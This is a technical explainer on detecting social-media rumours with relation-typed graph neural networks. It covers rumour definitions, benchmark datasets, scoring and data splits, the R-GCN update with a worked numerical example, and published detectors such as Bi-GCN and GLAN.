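# Rumour detection on social networks with relation-typed graph neural networks, and how well it generalises

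## What a rumour detector does and what it is tested on

A rumour detector is a program that estimates how likely a post on a social network is to be a rumour. People post far more claims than journalists or moderators can check by hand, so checkers need a way to choose which to check first. Many detectors use only the wording of the post. Others also use who wrote it, who replied and who passed it on. They represent this information as a network of linked items and run a neural network over the links. Here, "message" means the post being judged, not the comments and reposts it receives. The relation-typed version learns separate weights for each kind of link (user to message, message to comment, user to user). The detector gives each message a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1, which moderators can use to sort messages for review.

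To predict how well a rumour detector will work on future rumours, we need to know what examples it was trained on, and the word "rumour" does not describe them well.

### Unverified, or false?

*Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, a survey by Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017), defines a rumour as a circulating piece of information that nobody has verified when it appears. Most of the literature follows this definition. The information may later prove true or false, or stay unresolved. If someone tweets that a gunman is still at large before the police have confirmed it, that tweet is a rumour, and it remains one even if confirmation comes an hour later.

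The survey then splits the work into four steps. Rumour detection sorts a stream of posts into rumours and non-rumours. Rumour tracking gathers further posts about the same rumour, and stance classification labels each of those as supporting, denying, querying or commenting. The last step, which the survey calls veracity classification and others call rumour verification, estimates whether the rumour is true, false or still open. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) describes the first step as deciding whether a claim is worth verifying or is an opinion. The last step is much harder, including for people. One of the three researchers, who was not a professional journalist, judged which rumours in their data were true, and on the five largest news events agreed with the journalists on only 60–65% of the rumour stories.

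Other researchers use "rumour" to mean a falsehood. *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (2018), another survey, defines an "objective rumor" as "verified fake information" and makes detection the task of deciding whether a story is true. This definition has some merit, because false stories do most of the harm and a fact-checking site can supply the label afterwards, whereas labelling a story "unverified at the time" requires someone to reconstruct what was known at a given hour. But the fact-checker's label does not exist yet when a warning would be useful. Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter (2016), in *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media*, call the false-information definition questionable and want the system to flag everything unconfirmed, so that readers know it might prove false. A detector of unverified stories should therefore flag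 an early report that turns out to be right, while a detector of false stories should not.

Researchers switch between the two meanings, sometimes within a few paragraphs. Ma, Gao and Wong (2017), in *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning*, call rumours "fake information" in the abstract but define them as unverified in the introduction. *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (2025) defines a rumour as unverified information and then defines rumour detection as assessing its veracity. Mu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, distinguish detection from verification, then say in a footnote that they will use "rumor detection" for both for brevity. A score reported for "rumour detection" may therefore measure either task, and readers can tell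 which only from the class labels.

### Graphs, node vectors and neighbour aggregation

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between pairs of them. A message with three comments makes a graph of four nodes and three links. When people also reply to one another's comments, the links branch into a tree with the message at its root, called the propagation tree. Larger graphs also include users as nodes, and can connect many messages through the people who wrote or shared them.

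Each node starts with a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (Bian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives every post 5,000 numbers, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. Each number is high when the post uses that word often and other posts rarely do. At this stage, the message's vector contains no information about the replies.

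A graph neural network (GNN) changes that by neighbour aggregation. For each node, the network adds the neighbours' vectors to the node's own in a weighted sum, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, and applies a simple non-linear function to get the node's new vector. After one round, the message's vector reflects the words of its direct comments. After two rounds, it also reflects the comments on those comments, because the first round included them in the direct comments' vectors.

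The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is the plain, untyped version of this, and one formula gives the new vector of any node $i$:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i\, d_j}}\; W^{(l)} h_j^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $i$ at layer $l$; $N(i)$ is the set of nodes linked to $i$, including $i$ itself, because every node has a link to itself; $d_i$ is the number of links node $i$ has; $W^{(l)}$ is that layer's matrix of learned weights; and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

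The fraction scales each contribution down according to how many links the nodes at both ends have, so that a user with ten thousand contacts does not dominate the sum. In the four-node example, counting each node's link to itself, the message has four links and each comment has two. The message's own vector enters the sum with weight $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 0.25$, and each comment's vector with weight $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2} \approx 0.35$. These weights depend only on the graph's links, and training adjusts only $W^{(l)}$.

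Each layer has a single $W^{(l)}$, so user vectors and comment vectors are multiplied by the same matrix before they reach the message. Relation-typed networks remove this restriction. Bian and colleagues had already partly relaxed it without distinguishing types of node. A plain GCN ignores the direction in which a post spread, so their detector, Bi-GCN, runs two networks with separate weights over each propagation tree, one from the message down to the replies and one from the replies back up. It then averages the node vectors of each network and turns the two averages into a probability for every class.

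### The datasets

Most published scores come from a handful of collections, and each has a peculiarity that matters for how far a result will travel.

Ma and colleagues built Twitter15 and Twitter16 from two older collections, and the numbers in the names are the years in which the papers on those collections were published. The posts can be much older. Twitter15, for example, includes tweets about the driver who died with the actor Paul Walker in 2013. The 2018 survey dates the events in Twitter16 to between March and December 2015. Ma and colleagues kept only source tweets that had drawn many retweets or replies, and collected the propagation tree of each one. The trees average 223 posts in Twitter15 and 251 in Twitter16, and the smallest in either has 55, so neither dataset covers messages that only a few people have seen.

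The four classes are non-rumour, false rumour, true rumour and unverified rumour. Debunking sites such as Snopes and Emergent gave verdicts on whole events, and these became the events' labels. Each tweet inherited the label of its event, except that a tweet denying a false rumour was labelled "true" and a tweet denying a true rumour was labelled "false". A "true rumour" can therefore be either a claim that was later confirmed or a correction of a false claim.

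Researchers also reduce these four classes to two, which changes the task. *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) uses 372 "rumours" and 370 "non-rumours" from Twitter15. Those are the sizes of the true and false classes, so the paper has evidently dropped the actual non-rumours and the unverified rumours, which make up half the dataset. The remaining task appears to be verification. The paper also uses PHEME, where the two classes are rumour and non-rumour, and a rumour is an unverified claim.

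PHEME is the closest match to the unverified definition. Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter worked with journalists who told them when a promising news event had begun, then collected tweets as it unfolded and kept the heavily retweeted ones. After the coverage ended, the journalists read the tweets in chronological order and marked each as rumour or non-rumour, opening the replies when they wanted context. Because they had followed the stories live, they could tell what had been unconfirmed at the time. The dataset contains 5,802 tweets from five events between August 2014 and March 2015: the Ferguson unrest, the Ottawa shooting, the Sydney siege, the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. According to *ISBC* (2026), a paper on text representations that reuses the data, the cut-off was 100 retweets, or 25 for Germanwings. *ISBC* also reports that 1,008 of the rumours proved true, 393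 proved false and 571 were unresolved. Since just over half were true, a detector that had learned to spot falsehoods would be doing the wrong task on this dataset.

Kochkina and colleagues later released a nine-event version with 6,425 threads. The two versions are easy to confuse, and Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras attribute the five-event version's 5,802 tweets to nine events. The four added events are small, and each covers a single story. Rumours make up 229 of the 233 threads about Prince and Toronto, and all 14 threads about the footballer Michael Essien having Ebola. The share of rumours also varies among the five large events. It is 22% for the Charlie Hebdo tweets and slightly over half for those from Ottawa.

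Weibo16 comes from Sina Weibo, the Chinese microblogging platform. Some of its 4,664 posts date from around the end of 2012, judging by one that urges readers to pass on a traffic rule due in January 2013. The rumours are posts that the platform's own debunking service had exposed, so "rumour" means "false" in this dataset. Both studies by Mu's group describe the non-rumours as posts from mainstream Chinese media. *CED* (2018) describes them as posts from general threads that nobody had reported as rumours. *CED* may be more reliable on this point, since its team repeated the original collection method to gather more data. On either account, the two classes differ in more than truth. If the non-rumours come from news outlets, a detector can classify many posts correctly by recognising the style of a news outlet. If they come from general threads, nobody has checked whether they are true.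 Bian and colleagues nonetheless name the two classes "false rumor" and "true rumor". Mu, Song and colleagues also use Weibo20, a newer collection from the same debunking service, with 6,068 posts from 2016 to 2020.

*FakeNewsNet* (2018) has two parts, PolitiFact and GossipCop. Both consist of news articles, with the tweets that share them as social context. The fact-checking site PolitiFact supplies the labels for political news. GossipCop rates celebrity stories from 0 to 10, and *FakeNewsNet* counts anything below 5 as fake. Since GossipCop mostly features stories that fail its checks, the real entertainment news had to come from a single outlet, E! Online. Weibo16 has the same problem to a lesser degree. The dataset also shrinks as web pages disappear. *A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection* (2021) could retrieve only 15,151 of GossipCop's 16,817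 real articles, so two papers that use GossipCop may have trained their models on different articles.

*MuMiN* (Nielsen and McConville, 2022) is the only one of these collections released as a typed graph, with separate node types for tweets, replies, users, articles, images and hashtags. It starts from claims reviewed by 115 fact-checking organisations, in 41 languages and over more than a decade, and links each claim to tweets with similar meaning by comparing text vectors. A classifier trained on 2,500 hand-labelled verdicts sorted the organisations' free-text rulings into "misinformation" and "factual", with "half true" counted as misinformation and "mostly true" as factual. Almost everything in MuMiN is misinformation, presumably because fact-checkers seldom write up claims that are plainly correct.

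| Dataset | Items judged | Mix of classes | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 1,490 tweets | 374 non-rumour, 370 false, 372 true, 374 unverified | Ma and colleagues |
| Twitter16 | 818 tweets | 205 non-rumour, 205 false, 205 true, 203 unverified | Ma and colleagues |
| PHEME, five events | 5,802 tweets | 1,972 rumours (34%), 3,830 non-rumours | Zubiaga and colleagues |
| PHEME, nine events | 6,425 threads | 2,402 rumours (37%), 4,023 non-rumours | Kochkina and colleagues |
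| Weibo16 | 4,664 posts | 2,313 rumours (50%), 2,351 non-rumours | Mu and colleagues |
| PolitiFact | 1,056 articles | 432 fake (41%), 624 real | *A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection* |
| GossipCop | 22,140 articles | 5,323 fake (24%), 16,817 real | the same |
| MuMiN, largest version | 12,914 claims | about 95% misinformation | Nielsen and McConville |

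### How researchers score a detector and split the data

Accuracy is the share of items that a detector puts in the right class. It works well enough on Weibo16, where the classes are equal, and badly on MuMiN, where a program that answered "misinformation" every time would be about 95% accurate. For uneven classes researchers prefer the F1 score. Precision, $P$, is the share of the items assigned to a class that belong there. Recall, $R$, is the share of the items belonging to the class that the detector found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high, and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all $C$ classes:

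$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} F1_c$$

The program that always answers "misinformation" has an F1 of 0.97 on that class and 0 on the other, so its macro-F1 is 0.49.

Papers on rumour detection report different kinds of F1, and the scores can differ widely. Zubiaga and colleagues' survey describes the usual practice as scoring only the rumour class, while Mu and colleagues report macro-F1 on two-class datasets and a separate F1 for each class on Twitter15 and Twitter16. A program that labelled every tweet in the five-event PHEME a rumour would have an F1 of 0.51 on the rumour class and a macro-F1 of 0.25.

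Scores also depend on which items the researchers hold back for testing. In a random split, they shuffle the dataset and set part of it aside for testing, commonly 20%, and another 10% for tuning. Tweets about the same story, some of them near copies, then end up in both the training and test sets, and scores tend to be higher than on later posts. In a chronological split, they train on the oldest 70% of posts, tune on the next 10% and test on the newest 20%, which is closer to how a platform would use a detector.

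Splitting a dataset by date does not always work. Mu and colleagues found that the rumours and non-rumours in Twitter16 and Weibo16 do not overlap in time at all, so they sorted each class by date separately, split each in the same proportions, and merged the corresponding parts. This gives a usable test set, but in these two datasets anything in a post that reveals its date can still reveal its label.

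Leave-one-event-out testing holds back one news event, trains on all the others, and repeats this until every event has been held back once. Kochkina and colleagues, who use it on PHEME, consider it harder than the usual fixed split and more representative of the real world. They pool the predictions from all rounds before scoring, so the 2,079 Charlie Hebdo threads affect the score far more than the 14 about Essien. The method needs a dataset that groups posts by event, as PHEME does. Twitter15, Twitter16 and Weibo16 lack this grouping, so the nearest substitute for them is a split by date.

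## How a relation-typed graph network scores a message

The datasets record who posted a message, who reposted it and what people wrote in reply. A relation-typed detector turns this into a graph. The standard network for updating the graph's node vectors is the relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), which Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*. They designed it for knowledge bases, which store facts as labelled links ("Baryshnikov, educated at, Vaganova Academy"), and used it to fill in missing facts. Misinformation researchers later applied it to social networks.

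### From posts to a graph

Suppose Ana posts a claim that a bridge has collapsed. Ben and Carla repost it, and Dev comments "source?". The graph has one node for the message, one for Dev's comment and one for each user. User–message links join the message to Ana, Ben and Carla, who posted or reposted it. A message–comment link joins it to Dev's comment, and any reply to Dev attaches to that comment, as in a propagation tree. User–user links join people who reposted the same message or reposted each other, so here they join each pair among Ana, Ben and Carla. Papers usually call such a typed graph "heterogeneous".

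Detectors differ in which of these relations they use. *Rumor Detection with a novel graph neural network approach* (2024) uses user–message links and comment trees but no user–user links. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly embedding the local and global relations of heterogeneous graph*, describe GLAN, a detector that puts all of a dataset's messages and users into one graph. It relates two users who helped spread the same message, even if neither follows the other, and two messages that the same users spread. They reason that messages on unrelated topics probably deserve the same label if the same people keep passing them on.

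Linking every pair of users who reposted the same message makes the graph much larger. GLAN's Weibo graph has about 3.8 million posts for 4,664 messages, or about 816 per message. If a different person wrote each post, the average message would have 816 user–message links and about 332,000 pairs of users. Over the whole dataset, that makes roughly 1.5 billion user–user links, 400 times the number of user–message links. These links also add little information, because two people who reposted the same message are already connected through it in two steps. A direct link shortens that path and gives it its own weight.

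The number of relations is a design choice. *Introduction to MuMiN*, the guide to the dataset's files, lists replies to a tweet and quotations of a tweet separately, so a network trained on MuMiN can weight them differently. MuMiN also has links for following and for mentioning. Each link can carry information both ways, but a message contributes something different to its author's vector than the author contributes to the message's. Thanapalasingam, van Berkel and colleagues (2021), who rebuilt R-GCN from scratch in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks*, therefore add a reverse relation for every original one, plus a link from each node to itself, which turns $R$ relations into $2R+1$. User–message, message–comment and user–user links thus become seven relations, or six if the user–user link means the same in both directions.

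### What each node starts with

Messages and comments get their starting vectors from their text. Bian and colleagues use 5,000 word scores, while many later systems use a language model. Mehta and Goldwasser (2023), in *Interactively Learning Social Media Representations Improves News Source Factuality Detection*, run an R-GCN over users, articles and news outlets. Their network scores outlets rather than messages, but its inputs are typical. A sentence encoder, which is a language model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, turns each article into 768 numbers. Each user's vector has 773 numbers. The same encoder produces 768 of them from the profile description, and the other five record whether the account is verified and its numbers of followed accounts, followers, posts and likes received.

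The export code for MuMiN gives each reply a vector for its text, another for its language, and counts of its reposts, replies and quotations. GLAN computes 300 numbers from the words of each message, combines them with the text of its reposts, and then adds a vector unique to that message, which training adjusts directly. Each user also has such a vector, combined with counts of friends, followers and posts, or with random numbers where the counts are missing.

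Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave their network no descriptions of the nodes. Each node started with a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that node's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a weight matrix picks out one row or column of the matrix, so in effect the network learns a separate vector for every node under every relation. At 16 numbers per node, the size they mostly used for classification, a single relation covering the 2.7 million users in GLAN's Weibo graph would need 44 million weights, and the dataset has only 4,664 labels to fit them to.

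Vectors of different lengths, such as 773 and 768, cannot be averaged directly, so GLAN first multiplies the user and message vectors by separate matrices that bring them to a common length. An R-GCN can skip this step if each relation starts from only one kind of node, because the matrix for that relation can do the conversion.

### The update

To score a message, the network first updates its vector $h_i$ and then turns the result into a probability:

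$$h_i' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{r}\frac{1}{|N_r(i)|}\sum_{j\in N_r(i)} W_r\,h_j \;+\; W_0\,h_i\Big), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^{\top}h_i' + b)$$

The innermost part, $W_r h_j$, multiplies the vector of one neighbour $j$ by the weight matrix for relation $r$. All users who posted or reposted the message share one matrix, and all its comments share another. $N_r(i)$ is the set of neighbours that node $i$ has under relation $r$, and $|N_r(i)|$ is the number of them, so the inner sum and the fraction together average the multiplied vectors for each relation. The outer sum adds these averages.

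$W_0 h_i$ is the message's own contribution. The plain GCN of the previous section applies the same matrix to a node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors. Here the message's own vector has a separate matrix, so the network can learn how much to rely on the message's own words and how much on its surroundings. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The last step multiplies the updated vector by learned weights $w$, adds a learned constant $b$ and applies the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the suspiciousness score, $s_i$. Schlichtkrull and colleagues finish with a softmax, which produces a probability for each of several classes, and with two classes the sigmoid is equivalent. Only message nodes receive scores, although every node's vector goes through the same kind of update. Training adjusts all the weights to bring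 the scores close to the labels.

A GCN scales down each neighbour's contribution according to the number of links at both ends. Schlichtkrull and colleagues leave the scaling factor open in their relation-typed network, but in their classification experiments they divide only by the number of neighbours at the receiving end. An account that reposts thousands of messages a day then has the same weight in each message's average as one that rarely reposts.

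### A worked example

In this example, each vector is a single number. Every message's own state is 0.5, and higher states for users and comments mean they are more suspicious. The weights are set by hand to 0.5 for the message's own state ($W_0$), 0.3 for users and 0.9 for comments. The output is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4h' - 3.6)$.

Message A has two users, with states 0.8 and 0.2, and three comments, with states 1, 1 and 0. The users average 0.5 and the comments 0.67. The update gives

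$$h'_A = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.67 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.15 + 0.60 + 0.25 = 1.00,$$

and the score is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(0.4) = 0.60$.

Message B's users have states 1 and 1, and its comments have states 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so its users look worse than A's and its comments look better. This gives $h'_B = 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.85$ and a score of $\mathrm{sigmoid}(-0.2) = 0.45$. A scores higher because comments have three times the weight of users.

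An untyped network averages all five neighbours together and gets 0.6 for both messages. With a weight of 0.6, each message gets $h' = 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61$ and a score of 0.24.

| | Mean of users | Mean of comments | Typed score | Mean of all five | Untyped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Message B | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The untyped network gives A and B equal scores, and no choice of weight can change that. The neighbours of A and of B have the same five states in a different arrangement, so a network that ignores which neighbours are users and which are comments cannot tell the two messages apart. Adding up the neighbours' states or taking the largest would also produce a tie. The untyped scores are also lower, but this difference isn't meaningful because a different constant in the output would raise them.

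This problem is smaller in real detectors than the example suggests, because a user's vector seldom looks like a comment's. If user features and comment features occupy separate blocks of positions, with the unused block filled with zeros, a single weight matrix already has separate columns for each. This works only in the first layer, because after that all vectors share the same positions. It also cannot separate two relations that start from the same kind of node, such as reposting and following. The larger group also still dominates a single average. On a message with two users and 800 comments, the users make up about 0.25% of the untyped average, while the typed network averages them separately.

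### What a second layer reaches

In a propagation tree, a second layer brings in the replies to the comments. In a graph with users, it also brings in the users Ben is linked to and the other messages Ben has posted or reposted, so a user's history affects the score. The network receives those earlier messages as vectors, without any verdicts on them. If Ben reposted three claims that fact-checkers later rejected, the network receives the content of those claims, and labels influence the score only through the weights learned in training.

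Part of what comes back to the message is its own content, because the message is one of Ben's neighbours. For a user who has only ever reposted this one message, the second layer adds nothing about past behaviour.

The two-step limit also saves memory. In a two-layer R-GCN, nodes more than two links from any labelled node cannot affect the result, so Thanapalasingam and colleagues deleted them. This cut a graph of the Amsterdam Museum's collection from about 1.67 million nodes to 247,000, and from 6 million links to 876,000, with no loss of accuracy. Rumour graphs probably shrink less, because a popular account links directly to thousands of messages, which puts a large share of the dataset within two steps of each other.

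### Limiting the weights, and the cost per link

Using a separate matrix for each relation adds many weights. A matrix that turns 768 numbers into 128 has 98,304 weights, so seven of them have 688,128. Trained on 70% of Twitter16, about 570 messages, such a layer would have around 1,200 weights for each labelled example. The shortage of data is worst for rare relations. If only twenty training messages have a quotation, the quotation matrix has to learn from those twenty and may fit their peculiarities. Schlichtkrull and colleagues see this overfitting on rare relations as a central difficulty of their method.

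Their main remedy is basis decomposition. Instead of learning a free matrix for each relation, the network learns a small number $B$ of shared matrices $V_1, \dots, V_B$ and builds every $W_r$ as a mixture of them:

$$W_r = \sum_{b=1}^{B} a_{rb}\,V_b$$

Only the mixing coefficients $a_{rb}$ are specific to a relation. With two shared matrices, the layer above needs 196,608 shared weights and 14 coefficients, less than a third of the original number. A rare relation now has only two parameters of its own, and the rest are learned mostly from relations with plenty of data. Sharing also makes the network less flexible. With a single shared matrix, comments could count three times as much as users, as in the worked example, but the network could not extract different features from each. Mixing also requires all the matrices to have the same shape, so the detector must first convert user and text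 vectors to a common length.

Basis decomposition is more useful for knowledge bases than for rumour graphs. Thanapalasingam and colleagues used 40 shared matrices for the museum data, which has 122 relations, or 245 counting reverse links and self-links. For a rumour graph with seven relations, the method saves only a modest number of parameters, so whether to use it depends on how rare the rarest relation is.

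Thanapalasingam and colleagues cut the parameters further with a version whose first layer keeps only the diagonal of each matrix, so a relation can scale each number in a neighbour's vector but not combine the numbers. With 8% of the parameters, it came within 2.5 percentage points of their full R-GCN on three of four knowledge-base datasets and fell about six points short on the fourth. Vashishth, Sanyal and colleagues (2019), in *Composition-based Multi-Relational Graph Convolutional Networks*, also regard most earlier networks for typed links as over-parameterised. Their network learns a vector for each relation and combines it with the neighbour's vector. All these tests used general graph data, so they do not show how much performance a rumour detector would lose.

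The amount of computation in a layer depends on the order of operations. The network can multiply each user's vector by $W_r$ once and reuse the result for every message that the user touched, so each link only requires adding a 128-number vector. If the network gathers the neighbours first and multiplies afterwards, each link requires adding a 768-number vector. Thanapalasingam and colleagues recommend multiplying first when the input vectors are long and the outputs short, as here. Either way, the computation grows in proportion to the number of links, which is why the user–user pairs matter. Nielsen and McConville limit it by sampling 100 links of each type per node in the typed network they trained on MuMiN. A message with 50,000 reposts then takes no more computation than one with 100, but the detector uses only a sample of its audience.

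### What the averages hide

Averaging discards the number of users and comments. In the worked example, A's users have states 0.8 and 0.2. If a thousand users had reposted A, half with each state, the score would still be 0.60. A message with few comments can even score higher than one with many. If A had received only its first comment, with state 1, the comment average would be 1, $h'$ would be 1.30 and the score would be 0.83. A would then score higher than a message with 667 suspicious comments out of a thousand.

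Designers of an R-GCN can restore the neighbour count by storing the numbers of reposts and replies in each message's starting vector, where $W_0$ can use them. MuMiN's reply vectors already include these counts. Designers can also sum the neighbours' vectors without dividing, as in the formula in *RumorGuard* (2026), an untyped detector that builds a separate graph for each message and its replies. A sum preserves the count but can give popular messages very large vectors, so a detector trained on heavily shared posts may behave oddly on rarely shared ones.

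Missing relations cause a related problem. Before anyone has commented on A, the update has no comment term, so it gives $0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40$ and the score is 0.12. The score would also be 0.12 if A had three comments that all had state 0, so the formula can't distinguish a message with no comments from one whose comments are all harmless. In this example a new message therefore starts with a low score that can rise only as replies come in, which is a drawback for a tool meant to catch rumours early. Training could settle on weights that behave differently, but the network needs an explicit signal, such as a comment count, to distinguish the two cases. The formula also adds the averages for all relations, so a message with more kinds of link tends to end up with a larger vector. Thanapalasingam and colleagues suggest averaging over relations instead in deeper networks.

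Nodes with a great many links, or hubs, also weaken the signal. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that R-GCN beat the older methods they compared on two of their four classification datasets but did worse on the other two, where labelled items were connected to one another only through hubs. On one of these, R-GCN reached 73% accuracy against 81% for an older method. They suspected that dividing by a fixed count was partly responsible and proposed learning a weight for each neighbour, known as attention. On a social network, an account that reposts everything is a hub. Its updated vector is an average over thousands of unrelated messages, so it carries little information about any of them, yet it counts as much as any other user's vector in each message's user average.

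### Over-smoothing

Repeated averaging makes neighbouring nodes' states more alike, which researchers call over-smoothing. Suppose a message has state 0.5, its three comments have states 1, 1 and 0, and each round replaces every state with the plain average of itself and its neighbours. Each comment moves halfway towards the message's current state, because the message is its only neighbour. The gap between the first and third comments therefore halves each round, from 1 to about 0.03 after five rounds. In an R-GCN, the separate matrix $W_0$ should slow over-smoothing because the network can learn to preserve each node's own state, but nothing in the formula prevents it.

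In *Avoiding Over-smoothing in Social Media Rumor Detection with Pre-trained Propagation Tree Transformer*, Cui and Jia (2026) studied untyped detectors and argued that propagation trees are especially prone to over-smoothing. Across six Twitter and Weibo collections, 59% to 78% of replies answered the original message directly. Any two such replies are two links apart, so after two layers each reply's vector already contains some information from all the others. As Cui and Jia added layers, accuracy peaked at two on Twitter15 and Twitter16 and at three on two Weibo datasets, then fell. The fall does not prove that over-smoothing was the cause, because extra layers also add weights to fit to a few hundred messages. The attention-based network held up better, which fits their explanation, since attention lets a node average its neighbours selectively.

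Bian and colleagues also tested whether the direction of replies matters. A GCN that ignored direction did little better than one that passed information only up the tree or only down it, and on two datasets it did worse. Their Bi-GCN, which has separate weights for each direction, beat all of these. The links were the same in each case, so the gain came from treating the two directions as different relations. R-GCN does this too, through its reverse relations.

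There is less evidence on how many layers work best in typed graphs. Nielsen and McConville found that their typed network did worse on MuMiN with more than two layers, which they attributed to over-smoothing. Mehta and Goldwasser use five layers, in a graph where a news outlet's readers may be several links away. The best number of layers seems to depend on how far the useful information is from the node being scored.

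Yuan and colleagues want messages with the same spreaders to end up with similar vectors, but in a graph that joins many messages, the calculation that does this also causes over-smoothing. Similar vectors help when a group of accounts passes on mostly rumours. When the shared spreaders are busy accounts that repost both rumours and ordinary news, the vectors for the two kinds of message also become similar, and each additional layer makes them more so.

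### Scoring inside a fixed graph or in a new one

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested classification on one fixed graph. The nodes to be scored were present during training, with all their links, and only their labels were missing. This transductive setting measures how well a network fills in missing labels within a collection it already has. A platform, however, needs to score messages posted after training ends. Scoring nodes or whole graphs that were absent from training is called the inductive setting.

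Whether a detector can score a message posted after training depends mostly on its starting vectors. Some detectors learn a separate vector for each node, as R-GCN does with one-hot inputs and GLAN does for its messages and users. These detectors have no vector for a new message, so someone has to add the message to the graph and train again, or find a substitute vector. An R-GCN that starts from text and profile numbers can process any graph with the same relations, because its matrices $W_r$ belong to relations, not to nodes. *GCAN* (2020), which presents another fake-news detector, argues that multi-relational embedding methods in general cannot judge newly arriving tweets because they lack these vectors, but this is not true of all typed graph networks.

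Such a network has more information to use when established users spread a new message. The message joins the existing graph, and the second layer gathers what those users posted before. A new account has no earlier posts, so it contributes only its profile numbers and, through the second layer, the features of the message it has just posted. People who create accounts to spread a rumour can therefore avoid the part of the detector that relies on history.

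Other detectors avoid the difficulty by building a separate graph for each message. *TRGCN* (2026) and RumorGuard both represent a message and its replies as an untyped graph and classify the whole graph. Each test message is a new graph, so these detectors do not depend on its users having appeared in the training data. However, they cannot use information that links one message to another.

An R-GCN can score a graph it was not trained on, but the scores may be much less accurate. Mehta and Goldwasser trained an R-GCN to sort news outlets into high, mixed and low factual reliability, using data that included an earlier period of Black Lives Matter coverage. They then applied it to a later period, on a graph that shared no outlets, users or articles with the training graph and had no links to it. Scoring took minutes and needed no retraining, but accuracy fell from 66% on the established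 test set to 43%, and macro-F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.34. Random guessing among the three classes would be right about a third of the time. A detector that scores individual messages rather than outlets may do better or worse, but this test used ordinary text and profile features as starting vectors, the kind that let an R-GCN run on new graphs at all.

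## Published detectors with typed relations and their benchmark scores

Few published detectors apply the original R-GCN formula to messages. Most keep separate weights for different kinds of node or link but replace its plain averages with attention, which computes a weight for each neighbour from the vectors at both ends of the link. Several teams published such designs between 2019 and 2023, and each reported higher scores than earlier methods. Bi-GCN is the usual untyped detector to compare them with to see how much the typed relations contributed.

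### Bi-GCN, the untyped standard

Bi-GCN's downward and upward networks each have two layers and produce 64 numbers per post. During training, Bian and colleagues delete a random 20% of the links in every round, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular trees. They also attach a copy of the message's vector to every post after each layer:

$$\tilde h_i^{(k)} = \big[\,h_i^{(k)}\,;\,h_{\text{root}}^{(k-1)}\,\big]$$

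Here $h_i^{(k)}$ is the vector of post $i$ after layer $k$, $h_{\text{root}}^{(k-1)}$ is the message's vector from one layer earlier, and the semicolon means the two are joined end to end. Without the copies, the message's words would contribute little to the final average over the tree, which often has hundreds of posts. Every version of the network that the team tried did better with the copies.

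Bian and colleagues evaluated Bi-GCN in 2020 by splitting each dataset at random into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. Bi-GCN reached 88.6% accuracy on Twitter15, 88.0% on Twitter16 and 96.1% on Weibo16. It used only the words of the posts and the shape of the tree, with no information about users.

### GLAN: messages and users in one graph

GLAN, published a year earlier, handles reposts and users in separate stages. The first stage uses attention between the message and its reposts to compute a weighted sum of the repost vectors, then mixes this sum with the message's own vector in proportions set by a learned gate.

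The second stage works on the shared graph of messages and users. Each message gathers the vectors of the users who posted or reposted it:

$$m_j^{\text{global}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i\in N(j)} \alpha_{ji}\,W_u\,u_i\Big)$$

The vector $u_i$ describes user $i$, $W_u$ is a learned matrix for users, and $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention weight of user $i$ for message $j$. These weights add up to 1 over the message's users. R-GCN's user term has the same form, except that every user gets the same weight. GLAN also combines the vectors of each user's messages in this way, with a different matrix and different attention weights, so it has two relations, user to message and message to user. It then joins the results of the two stages and computes a probability for each class.

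Yuan and colleagues compared GLAN with nine earlier methods, of which the strongest classified a message by the sequence of users who had passed it on. GLAN beat that method by 6.3 percentage points on Twitter15, 3.9 on Twitter16 and 2.5 on Weibo16. They then removed parts of the detector and measured accuracy again:

| Version of GLAN | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | Weibo16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.5% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
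| Without the user–message graph | 83.8% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Without attention over reposts | 82.7% | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| Words of the message only | 75.4% | 71.3% | 81.4% |

Removing the user–message graph lowers accuracy by 2.7 to 6.7 points. The message's words alone give 75.4% on Twitter15, where guessing among four equal classes would give 25%. On Twitter16, adding reposts to the words raises accuracy by 16 points, and adding the graph raises it by less than three more.

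This ablation measures how much the whole graph contributes. Yuan and colleagues did not report a test of the typed relations, which would keep the graph but use a single shared matrix for messages and users.

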